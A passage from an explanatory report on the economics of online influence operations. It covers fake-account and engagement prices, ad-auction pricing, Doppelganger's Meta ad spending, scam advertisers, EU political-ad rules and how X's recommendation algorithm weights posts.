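Dividing the price by the share of items that survived gives a cost of 0.28 cents per surviving item in 2024 and 0.35 cents in 2025. By this measure, engagement became about a quarter more expensive because platforms removed more of it. The comparison is rough because the mix of items bought differed between the two years.

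The 2025 total is also less certain than the others. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give the same cost, €252, for the main experiment and for a separate test with advertisements. The numbers of comments are also nearly the same, 17,553 and 17,442, so the two sets of figures may overlap.

In the advertising test, the researchers bought fake accounts, used them to place advertisements and then bought comments on those advertisements. They spent €130 on the advertisements themselves and got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or 63 cents per thousand views. Fake views on X cost about 6 cents per thousand, since €10 bought 156,000 of them. The advertisements cost about ten times as much per view but, unlike fake views, they reached the platform's users.

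Sellers don't seem to earn much from each customer. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which worked on the 2025 experiment, traced payments to a few sellers' cryptocurrency addresses. One address, belonging to an apparently Russian seller, received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. That is about $10,000 a month, one hundredth of Project Lakhta's monthly spending. The seller probably had other addresses, so this is a minimum. Its income peaked in 2024, a year of many elections, and dropped sharply afterwards.

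Politics is still a minor part of this trade. The accounts that delivered the centre's orders mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products. Some also followed Indian politicians, criticised Argentina's president or, increasingly in 2025, praised China's military strength.

### The price of a written comment

In 2024, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk found that comments were "several times more expensive" than likes or views, and attributed the difference to the labour involved. A like takes one click, but a comment has to be written. If AI now does the writing, the price gap should have narrowed.

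The available prices suggest this, although they compare comments with views, not likes. In a 2022 study that Dek co-wrote, about €10 bought 200 comments or 90,000 views, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. In the 2025 advertising test, 17,442 comments cost €121, or 0.7 cents each, about 108 times the price of a fake view on X.

Those two ratios come from different platforms and sellers, so the real change could be much smaller. In the advertising test, Instagram posts also received more than three times the comments ordered, while TikTok posts received none. The Instagram surplus lowers the price per comment, which makes that price a poor guide to what a seller would normally charge.

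The cheapest human-written comment in Musser's data cost 6 US cents, close to the 5 cents sellers asked for a comment in 2022. People probably didn't write the comments priced at 0.7 euro cents one at a time, because a writer on the lowest troll-farm wage would have to produce about 175 of them an hour to cover that wage, even if the seller took no profit.

That doesn't prove AI wrote the comments, because software could reuse stock phrases long before language models existed. None of the experiments tested where the comments came from. The 2025 experiment did compare AI-generated posts with handmade ones, but only to see how quickly the fake engagement arrived, and the results differed by platform. AI has probably helped to narrow the gap, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

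AI may matter more for comments that respond to a particular conversation. Cyabra, a company that contributed an analysis to the 2025 experiment, describes newer fake accounts that leave on-topic comments under posts by journalists and influencers. A stock phrase would stand out there, and before language models an operator would have needed a person to read the post and write the comment. Of 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% as fake. No price for on-topic comments of this kind seems to be public.

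### Replacement cost

An account's purchase price is misleading if the platform soon removes it. The better measure is what the account costs over its lifetime, divided by what it publishes:

cost per post = (purchase + daily upkeep × days before removal) ÷ (posts a day × days before removal)

Suppose a bulk account costs 10 cents to buy and 1 cent a day to run, while a persona with photographs, a history and some followers costs $50 to build and 50 cents a day to run. Both post 20 times a day, the quota in the Argentine campaign. That quota and the 10-cent price come from real cases, and the other figures are hypothetical.

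| Removed after | Bulk account, per post | Built persona, per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.55 cents | $2.53 |
| 7 days | 0.12 cents | 38 cents |
| 30 days | 0.07 cents | 11 cents |
| 1 year | 0.05 cents | 3 cents |

Even if a bulk account lasts only a day, it adds about half a cent to each post, far less than the 12 cents for an AI draft with a human reviewer. The account would cost nearly as much as the text only if the platform removed it after its first post. But if the persona lasts a day, each of its posts costs more than any human-written post in Musser's range, so its owner has good reason to be careful with it.

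Fredheim and colleagues expect removals to raise market prices too, because sellers have to replace the accounts and pass on the expense. The 2025 results partly support this. X removed 82% of the accounts that had delivered engagement, and it was the most expensive platform for a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers. But a ready-made X account cost 1.3 euro cents, among the lowest prices in the experiment.

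VKontakte fits this pattern poorly, because the price of its package fell even though the platform removed 96% of the accounts and a new one cost 71.5 euro cents. One reason may be that 70% of the fake engagement stayed online. A customer who bought 100 likes loses nothing when the accounts behind them disappear, as long as the likes remain.

Across the seven platforms, an average of 50% of the accounts were gone after five weeks, up from about 13% in 2024. TikTok removed only 4%.

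### China's "cyber special operations"

The Chinese state campaign, with its hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts, could easily afford replacements. Its ChatGPT user edited status reports that referred to the work as "cyber special operations". According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

In October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the user had returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

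OpenAI's investigators found some of the posts that were still online. No video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views in late November. Its posts on X typically had no likes or replies, and the campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators may have missed posts that did better, because platforms had already deleted part of the evidence.

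Replacing 200 accounts would have cost about $20 at the average price for X, or $986 at the Japanese average. If an operator earns $1,000 a month (an invented wage), the 300 operators in this province cost $300,000 a month, so replacing the lost accounts would take up very little of the budget. The campaign did lose time to the removals, because an account that lasts three days cannot gather followers.

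The wider programme did little better. The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those reactions may have come from the operation's own accounts.

For some of the accounts, views hardly mattered. The user described more than 50 fake accounts that harassed a single pro-Taiwan account on X, and dozens that impersonated the dissident Hui Bo so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI found fakes of Hui at the top of X's search results. The user also claimed that some targets posted less or gave up entirely. A cost per post or per view would understate what operators get for their money from this kind of harassment.

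### What would raise the price

According to Euronews (2025), the Cambridge team wants governments to regulate SIM cards and enforce identity checks, which it expects would make fake accounts more expensive. It cites the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. Because both countries have both conditions, the comparison can't separate the effect of SIM card prices from that of identity checks.

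A national rule also protects a country only partly. An operator who targets Japanese users on X can register accounts with British numbers for about 10 cents each. The price of Japanese numbers matters mainly on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign country code would expose the account. The researchers propose that other platforms display an account's country of origin, as X has begun to do, but they acknowledge that operators can get around such labels.

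A stricter law in Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties. By September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. Prices for VKontakte accounts rose more that year than prices for accounts on any other platform, which fits the law's timing. But the cheapest phone verification for VKontakte fell in price, so a shortage of numbers can't fully explain the increase. VKontakte also removed far more fake accounts in 2025 than in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues consider those removals consistent with wider efforts to strengthen digital control, but don't claim to know the cause.

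Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and its ban on SIM farms was due to take effect six months later. The ban covers both supply and possession, with an unlimited fine in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*. It exempts people who have a good reason or have made adequate checks, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* gives guidance on legitimate uses. British phone numbers are among the cheapest in the index, so a successful ban should raise their price.

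Platforms could also remove accounts faster, but they may not want to. Huang and Liu (2025), in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, modelled a market in which influencers can buy fake followers. According to a summary by Texas Tech University, a platform that cares mainly about profit may prefer weak enforcement because inflated numbers make it more attractive to advertisers. Even a platform that values its users' trust may choose less enforcement than its users would like. In the model, better detection technology avoided the unintended effects of some other measures.

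Faster removal can also hurt real users, because false reports become more useful the quicker a platform acts on them. The Chinese operators claimed to have provoked Hui Bo into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025.

Identity checks have a more serious drawback, because they can reduce privacy and anonymity. *AI-driven disinformation*, a set of policy recommendations, acknowledges this trade-off but proposes stricter checks for accounts with a large reach and for political advertisers. One of the Chinese status reports described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of having posted a pro-Taiwan tweet. If X had kept the account holder's identity on file and the police could have obtained it, they would not have needed to guess who posted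 the tweet. Checking everyone would also shut out people without identity documents, and raising the price of SIM cards to deter fake accounts would raise it for real users too.

Limiting identity checks to advertisers would spare most users. VKontakte already requires advertisers to pass a government-run identity check, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues excluded the platform from their advertising test. They had no trouble buying ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

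## How advertising auctions price a political message

An advertising account reaches people only when its owner buys views. Whenever a big platform is about to show a user an advertisement, it runs an automatic ad auction to decide which advertisement fills the slot and at what price, and the highest bidder does not always win.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains the contest in outline. The system first gathers the advertisements whose chosen audience includes the user. Then, according to a help page from Instagram, it scores each one on three things:

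- The bid is what the advertiser offers for a result, such as a click.
- The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will respond. Machine learning models may calculate it partly from the user's activity on and off Meta's services.
- The quality score reflects feedback, including how people react when they see or hide the advertisement. Sensational wording counts against it.

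Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes the sum as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Suppose the ministry from the treaty campaign competes with a furniture shop for one slot.

| | Ministry | Furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $6 | $10 |
| Predicted chance of a click per showing | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Bid × chance | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cents |
| Quality | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
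| Total value | 1.3 cents | 1.1 cents |

The ministry wins, although the shop bid two-thirds more.

Meta is less specific about what the winner pays. Its *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, puts the cost of a result at around the bid or below it. Google likewise tells search advertisers that they often pay less than their maximum. If the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total value of 1.1 cents, the ministry has to pay 1 cent per showing, because quality supplies the other 0.1 cents. That is a CPM of $10, or $5 per click at one click per 500 showings. Both prices match the ministry's original budget.

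If a better advertisement doubles the predicted response to 0.4%, the ministry still pays 1 cent per showing, so the CPM stays at $10, but a click costs only $2.50. If the quality score rises to 0.4 cents instead, the CPM falls to $7. An inflammatory message could therefore be cheap per click but expensive per view, because some people respond to it and others hide it.

### Testing many versions

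Cheap text could lower the price of a click by letting an advertiser try many versions and keep the best. Meta already offers a tool in which a language model suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of using a better model to write advertisements. The researchers all work or have worked for Meta. For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two models, both built on a small open-weight Llama 2 model. The first was trained to imitate well-written advertisements. The second, AdLlama, was also trained on how past advertisements had performed. The researchers collected cases where an advertiser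 had changed only the text, and marked the version with the higher click-through rate as better. They trained a scoring model on these pairs, then rewarded AdLlama for writing text that scored well.

Advertisers who had AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click-through rate, with clicks on roughly 3.3% of showings instead of 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. These advertisers also created more ad versions, about 20 each instead of 17.

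If the ministry gained as much, its $20,000 would buy 4,268 clicks instead of 4,000, a modest discount that brings the price to $4.69 each. The experiment can't show how large the discount would be compared with human writing, because both groups had an AI model. Advertisers could also edit or ignore the model's suggestions. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to measure well, and clicks are even weaker evidence of changed opinions than of purchases.

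Testing also has a cost that cheap text doesn't touch, because each version needs enough showings to reveal how good it is. A common rule of thumb for comparing two versions is

showings per version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the average click rate and *d* is the difference the advertiser wants to detect. It gives an 80% chance of spotting a real difference. To tell a click rate of 0.2% from one of 0.24%, the ministry needs about 220,000 showings of each version, which cost $2,200 at its CPM. Its whole advertising budget would cover nine versions. Writing nine versions costs about $4 by hand, at Musser's mean price, or $1 with an AI draft and a human reviewer.

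So a shortage of text never limited this kind of testing. The test showings still reach real people, and large differences take far fewer showings to detect. About 12,000 showings of each version would distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%. The more valuable use of AI may be to predict which version will win before anyone pays to show it. AdLlama's training did something like this, but it relied on Meta's records of past advertisements, which a covert campaign doesn't have.

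### A discount for reaching people who agree

The predicted response depends on the user as well as the text, so the same advertisement has a different price for different audiences. Facebook subsidised more relevant ads in its auction, and used to tell advertisers that they "often cost less and see more results". Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads to find out how this affects political advertising.

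Researchers ran Facebook advertisements for Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the American presidency, and for Donald Trump, most of them copied from the real campaigns. They also ran a neutral advertisement that encouraged people to vote. Within each test, the advertisements ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience. On the first day of one test, a thousand showings to users whom Facebook had classed as conservative cost $15.39 for Sanders and $10.98 for Trump. The neutral advertisement cost $12.65 among conservatives and $12.07 among liberals, so conservatives weren't much more expensive to reach in general. Among liberals, Sanders's advertisements cost less than Trump's.

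In a week-long test, the researchers had Facebook show each advertisement only once per user, so it had to work through the whole audience. The Sanders advertisement cost about $5 to show to the first thousand liberals and about $10 to show to the first thousand conservatives. After it had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. Facebook had evidently shown it first to the users who were cheapest to reach. Throughout the test, each candidate paid two to four times as much as the rival to reach users on the rival's side.

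Users' reactions can't fully explain the difference. In another test, everyone saw the same neutral advertisement, but Facebook's software associated each copy with a different candidate's website. It still cost 1.5 times as much to reach the same number of conservatives with the Sanders copy as with the Trump copy.

If this holds generally, stirring up supporters is cheaper than converting opponents. The ministry could pay less to reach voters who already dislike the treaty, but few of them need persuading. If the treaty's supporters cost three times as much to reach, the advertisement has to persuade three times as large a share of them to be equally good value.

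Later evidence suggests that the penalty can be much smaller. *The Cost of Reach*, a study run with three Dutch parties during the 2022 municipal elections, placed 135 identical advertisements from the parties' own accounts. One party paid 9% to 11% less per thousand users, but the differences between audiences didn't always follow the expected pattern. The gaps may have been narrower because identical texts and images gave the algorithm less information than rival candidates' advertisements did.

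Prices in real elections vary a great deal:

| Election | Advertiser | Approximate price per thousand showings |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 | Greens | €27.60 |
| | Average | €7.90 |
| | AfD | €4.90 |
| France, 2022 | All political advertisers | €5.40 |
| Australia, 2022 | United Australia Party | A$42 |
| | Labor | A$17 |
| European Parliament, 2024 | Populist parties | €3.90 |
| | Other parties | €3.10 |

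The German prices come from figures in PsyPost's *Facebook and Instagram's algorithmic favoritism towards extremist parties revealed in new study*, which summarises *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023). The French price comes from the totals in *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (2023), and the Australian prices come from *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025). The European prices come from *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), which covers over 110,000 advertisements in 25 countries.

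In Germany, the far-right AfD paid less than a fifth of what the Greens paid per showing of an ad. One of the German study's researchers suggested that incendiary topics attract attention, which the algorithm rewards. But across Europe in 2024, populist parties accounted for 25% of ad spending and only 21% of showings, so they paid about a quarter more per showing than other parties. They may have spent more in countries where ads are expensive. Either way, the German result doesn't establish that extreme messages get a discount everywhere.

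After the advertiser has chosen an audience, the algorithm also influences who in it sees the message. Bär, Corso and colleagues studied advertisements that weren't targeted by sex. After they controlled for content, age targeting, country and other factors, the male share of the audience minus the female share was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for others.

### Doppelganger's advertising accounts

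Researchers seldom learn what a covert campaign paid for its advertisements. Doppelganger, a Russian operation active since 2022, is an exception. It is best known for fake copies of real news websites, and it bought Facebook advertisements to send people to them. The Social Design Agency, the contractor that claimed 33.9 million comments in four months, ran the operation.

Thousands of the agency's files leaked to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news outlet Delfi Estonia. They include 480 screenshots from the tool that Facebook gives advertisers to manage their campaigns. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, used an AI model to extract the numbers. The screenshots cover at least 170 fake accounts that targeted Germany and Italy, and these are the minimum totals for May to July 2022:

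| Result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Showings | 15.2 million |
| Clicks to propaganda websites | 74,000 |
| Spending | $48,000 |
| Cost per thousand showings | $3.16 |
| Cost per click | 65 cents |

The price was low. Political advertisers in France paid about €5.40 per thousand showings in the first half of that year, when a euro was worth slightly more than a dollar. Even so, the agency paid more for a single click than for five AI-drafted posts reviewed by a human.

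Bouchaud and colleagues also calculated an average CPM of $3.22 and an average click-through rate of 0.57%, both based on accounts reached rather than showings. The averages differ from what the totals imply (74,000 clicks are 0.49% of 15.2 million showings), possibly because an average across screenshots gives small campaigns the same weight as large ones. Individual results varied widely. One account that targeted Italy in June 2022 spent $321.90 to reach 71,677 people and got 222 clicks, at $1.45 each.

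The agency could turn a news event into advertisements within days. The researchers matched 76 of the 452 agency-drawn cartoons in its files to 360 advertisements on Meta's platforms. About two-thirds of the matched cartoons appeared in an advertisement less than a week after the agency drew them, and three appeared the same day. Notes from a meeting in June 2023 mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Doppelganger advertisements falsely accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. They reached 237,000 accounts in two or three days. Reaching that many accounts would have cost about $760 at the 2022 price.

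### The estimate for 2023 and 2024

No screenshots in the leak show what the agency paid after the European Union sanctioned it in July 2023, so Bouchaud and colleagues had to estimate. From August 2023, to comply with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, Meta published the reach of every advertisement shown in the EU, though not the exact price or the clicks. The researchers had found more than 8,000 Doppelganger advertisements from then until October 2024. They applied the 2022 averages to them:

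spending = accounts reached ÷ 1,000 × $3.22

clicks = accounts reached by advertisements with links × 0.57%

The body of the report gives total spending of $330,616 and about 192,000 clicks. Working backwards from the report's figures gives a reach of about 103 million accounts, counting an account once for each advertisement it saw, with about a third of that reach coming from advertisements with links. The average advertisement cost about $41 and reached nearly 13,000 accounts.

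The report's summary gives different totals of about $338,000 and 123,000 clicks. The quarterly estimates in the body add up to $330,616, so that is the better figure for spending. There is no similar way to check the number of clicks.

Bouchaud and colleagues put the standard deviation of their spending estimate at $2,300, which greatly understates the real uncertainty. That figure seems to allow for differences between advertisements but not for a change in the average price after 2022. If the price had risen by half, the agency would have spent almost $500,000. European parties paid about €3.30 per thousand showings in spring 2024, which suggests $3.22 was still a reasonable guess. The estimate also leaves out any advertisements the researchers missed and all those outside France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

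By these figures, the campaign spent less than $30,000 a month on Meta ads in those four countries, under 3% of Project Lakhta's total monthly spending.

### Meta's account of Doppelganger

Meta attributed Doppelganger to the Social Design Agency and another Russian company in 2022, long before the leak, and reported about $105,000 in advertising. In August 2023 it called Doppelganger "the largest and most aggressively persistent covert influence operation from Russia", but described its impact on the platform as low.

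Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin disputed that in *No Embargo In Sight*. They found 3,826 pro-Russian advertisements that reached 38 million accounts, again counting repeats, in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of the advertisements. The two positions are partly compatible, because the researchers measured reach, not whether the advertisements changed opinions.

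In early 2024 Meta reported that its defences were forcing the operation into lower-quality work. It published five examples of advertisements that its automatic systems had blocked, four before anyone saw them and the fifth within hours. Leaked June 2024 notes from a private agency meeting offer some support. Staff complained that political advertising in Germany was "100% disabled", although they still saw loopholes in France, Italy and Poland. These private complaints are better evidence of real pressure than Meta's selected examples, and they also show that the pressure varied by country.

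### Scammers on the same platform

Covert political campaigns buy much less advertising than commercial fraudsters do. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center investigated eight deceptive networks that had placed more than 160,000 election and social-issue advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many of the ads promised government money that didn't exist, and some of these used AI-generated imitations of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's voices. People who clicked might give their details to telemarketers, pay for subscriptions they hadn't noticed or lose their health insurance.

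The networks spent just over $25 million and got nearly 900 million views, or about $28 per thousand. That figure is a maximum, because ProPublica used the lowest number in each range that Meta publishes. It is almost nine times what Doppelganger paid per thousand views.

Part of the gap is probably geographic. Ali and colleagues paid over $12 per thousand showings in the United States in 2019 for a neutral advertisement that wasn't trying to sell anything. The scammers also needed more from each viewer. An advertiser who wants people to fill in a form has to compete for the few who are likely to do it, often against honest insurers and retailers. A profitable scam can also afford a high price. If one viewer in 2,000 brings in $60 (invented figures), the advertiser breaks even at $30 per thousand showings and can keep buying indefinitely. Doppelganger earned nothing from its readers, so its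 budget limited how many views it could buy.

Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (2025) identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,600 political advertisements. Its totals don't include views, so they can't be used to calculate a CPM, but the average advertisement cost about $325, compared with $156 for the networks ProPublica investigated and $41 for Doppelganger. Adding this spending to ProPublica's total could count some money twice, because some of the advertisers appear to belong to a network that both organizations had already covered in 2024.

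Meta told ProPublica that its systems had already disabled a large portion of the pages and that it had acted against the rest. By ProPublica's count, Meta had disabled about 140 of the more than 340 pages before ProPublica contacted it. Four of the networks ran over 5,000 new advertisements in October 2024, after the removals. In the Tech Transparency Project's sample, Meta had removed advertisements from all 63 scammers within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising on 30 September 2025. Six accounts spent more than $1 million each before they disappeared. Responding to those findings, Meta told *The New York Times* that it enforced its rules vigorously and that scammers kept changing their tactics.

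If Meta misses advertisers this large, a campaign that spends $41 at a time has little to fear from size alone.

### What raises the price

Losing an account adds to the price of the views it bought:

full price per thousand = CPM + cost of the account ÷ thousands reached before removal

Suppose the platform removes an account after it runs one Doppelganger advertisement with the average reach of nearly 13,000 people. An account that cost 10 cents adds less than a cent to the CPM of $3.22, while one that cost $50 adds almost $4, more than doubling the price. Removing accounts therefore raises the price of advertising very little unless new accounts are expensive, and verification is the usual way to make them expensive.

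In the United States, Meta requires political advertisers to submit official identification and an American postal address. Organisations can prove who they are with a tax number or a federal election registration, but Meta also accepts weaker evidence from some groups and later let advertisers name their own Facebook page as the payer. Google requires a tax number or an election registration from organisations. Since 2021 it has also checked the identity and licences of American health insurance advertisers, and ProPublica found no such rule at Meta. More than 100,000 of the advertisements in ProPublica's investigation did not name the person or organisation really responsible, so Meta's checks evidently had not made it hard to use a false identity.

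Verification has a second weakness because advertisers decide whether to declare themselves political. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin trained a language model to recognise political advertisements and ran it on 30 million advertisements from 16 EU countries in early 2024. They estimated that 66% of the political ones were undeclared, and that Meta caught fewer than 5% of those. Meta moderated about 16% of the 293 undeclared French advertisements that mentioned President Macron by name. It also wrongly labelled advertisements as political, since about 60% of the undeclared ones it labelled didn't seem to fit its own definition. Stricter checks on advertisers who declared themselves political would mostly have burdened honest advertisers.

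Ad libraries, the public archives of advertisements, make a campaign easier to find. Both Doppelganger investigations depended on Meta's, which Bouchaud and colleagues considered better than those of X, Snapchat and Bing. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its library's poor transparency. But Meta's library did not always show who was behind an advertisement. It listed Doppelganger advertisers under randomly generated names, and other advertisers had entered a single full stop or the word "Fake" as the beneficiary. Meta keeps American political advertisements in the library for seven years but deletes most EU advertisements after one, so researchers had to keep their own copies.

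Sanctions didn't reduce the reach of Doppelganger's advertisements, although in theory they should have made the advertisements impossible to buy. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2024, after the EU, and Britain followed in October. Estimated spending rose from about $26,000 a month in late 2023 to $29,000 in early 2024 and $32,000 between April and July. Because the estimate assumes a constant price, this increase shows only that the advertisements reached more people. The agency may have paid more than before, for example to intermediaries who handled its payments, but the leak doesn't reveal how it got money to Meta.

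### The EU's rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The EU adopted a regulation on political advertising in March 2024, and most of it took effect on 10 October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor, and the public must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid. The regulation restricts the use of personal data for targeting, and it bans political advertisements by sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their annual turnover.

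Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU, and Meta did the same in July 2025. Both complained that the EU's rules were unworkable. Meta's ban covers advertisements about social issues as well as elections.

A party or charity that obeys the ban cannot buy advertisements on Facebook at any price and has to reach its audience some other way. A covert campaign, which never declared its advertisements, still faces the same automatic checks as before. If Meta's detection were no better than in early 2024, more than 95% of undeclared political advertisements would get through. Because declared advertisers no longer compete for the users most interested in politics, those users could become slightly cheaper to reach.

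The ban removes one obstacle to enforcement, because reviewers no longer have to check whether a political advertiser filled in the right forms. But they still have to recognise an advertisement as political, and Meta's earlier record on that was poor. In April 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta over, among other things, deceptive advertising and disinformation.

Fake advertisers could still place advertisements in 2025, when the NATO centre's researchers did so through bought accounts. Their posts were non-political, so the test doesn't show whether a political message would have passed review.

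## How recommendation feeds give reach away, and to whom

Advertisers know roughly what a thousand views will cost. Views from a recommendation algorithm are free, but the platform decides which posts each user sees, so a campaign can't choose how many views it gets, and most posts reach hardly anyone.

X's feed is the one outsiders know most about. X is the only major social network that has opened up parts of its algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article found the January 2026 release of little use for understanding how X works. A much fuller release on 13 August 2026 included the values X uses to rank posts, and X has kept changing those values since.

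### From a few thousand posts to 35

JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, traces what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed. Antipov (2026) gives a similar account in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site.

1. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A system called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, an AI model, looks for strangers' posts that suit the user's past behaviour.
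2. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and most posts older than 48 hours.
3. For each remaining post, Phoenix predicts about sixty responses, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or report it.
4. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
5. X adjusts the scores, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.
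6. The best 50 posts go through a final safety check, and the user gets 35.

The score in step 4 is

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

where each *P* is the predicted chance of one response and each *w* is its weight. Suppose one of the treaty campaign's invented farmers posts a calm complaint and another posts an angry one. The weights below are X's from August, and the chances are invented.

| Response | Weight | Calm post: chance | Points | Angry post: chance | Points |
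|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0100 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 | 0.8% | 0.0400 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 | 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| Total | | | 0.0184 | | 0.0168 |
| After the 25% discount for strangers | | | 0.0138 | | 0.0126 |

The angry post is twice as likely to get a reply, but also twice as likely to get a "not interested", and its score is lower overall. At these weights, one extra "not interested" cancels almost nine extra replies. Anger therefore helps a post only among users who are much more likely to reply to it than to mark it "not interested".

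A report has a weight of −234, which led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The weights apply to the predicted chance of each reaction, and Antipov explains that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. This also limits what a campaign can achieve by mass-reporting its opponents, as the Chinese operators claimed to have done to Hui Bo. According to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person who reacted. JOPR adds that mass reports could still affect moderation, which works separately.

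The weights change often. By early December 2026 a like was worth 0.708 and a "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. Both weights had grown in size since August, but the like's had grown faster, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

Publishing the weights doesn't make the feed predictable, because the chances come from a model that X trains on its own data. Outsiders also can't be sure that X runs exactly the code it publishes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the September 2025 version and found 13 places where the working code depended on something X had withheld. X had set all 30 ranking weights in that version to zero and stored the real values elsewhere. The August release included the real values, though Mick found at least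 one switch still missing from the newest code.

### Why a new account gets almost no views

An account without followers gets no readers through Thunder, so all its readers have to be strangers. Phoenix can find a stranger's post, but it has little information about a post nobody has responded to yet. In the 2025 code, X looked up one measure of how well a post matched a user's interests only if the post had at least nine likes.

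Posts from accounts a user doesn't follow also face stricter rules. X cuts their scores by 25%, and JOPR counted 26 safety checks that X skips when the user follows the author. One of the stricter checks uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. An account that trips it can still reach its followers, but a new account has none to reach.

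X does give unknown authors a little extra reach. In August it could lift one post per feed to around the 15th or 16th place if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. By December, in Mick's reading, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, restricted the lift to a post's first two hours or first 200 views, and was using early likes to choose which post to lift. The higher limit probably hurt brand-new accounts, which now compete for a single place with accounts that have tens of thousands of followers, some of whom will like a post within minutes.

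Early engagement matters even though X's formula contains no count of likes, because it helps X find a post and decide whether to try showing it to strangers. A campaign can buy likes for a fraction of a cent each, but the NATO centre's experiments mainly tested whether platforms remove bought likes and don't show how many real views those likes bring.

### Paying for a badge

X also sells subscriptions that come with a blue checkmark. Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2023 code that the checkmark multiplied an author's score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. A higher score didn't necessarily bring proportionally more views, because posts compete for a few dozen places in a feed. Doubling the score of a post in 60th place may get it into the feed, while a post in 2,000th place may gain nothing.

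The 2025 version no longer had those multipliers. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input, but the code didn't show how much it affected ranking. JOPR's account of the August 2026 formula lists no bonus for subscribers.

Subscribers to X Premium get far more views than other users. Social Media Today reports that the software company Buffer analysed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts and found that Premium accounts had about ten times the average reach of others. In Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?*, regular accounts typically reached fewer than 100 people per post, and their median engagement rate was zero. The cheapest subscription, at $3 a month, brought little or no gain. The subscription itself probably accounts for less than the full tenfold difference, since people who pay are more likely to have an audience already and to work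 at keeping it.

### Which politics the feed prefers

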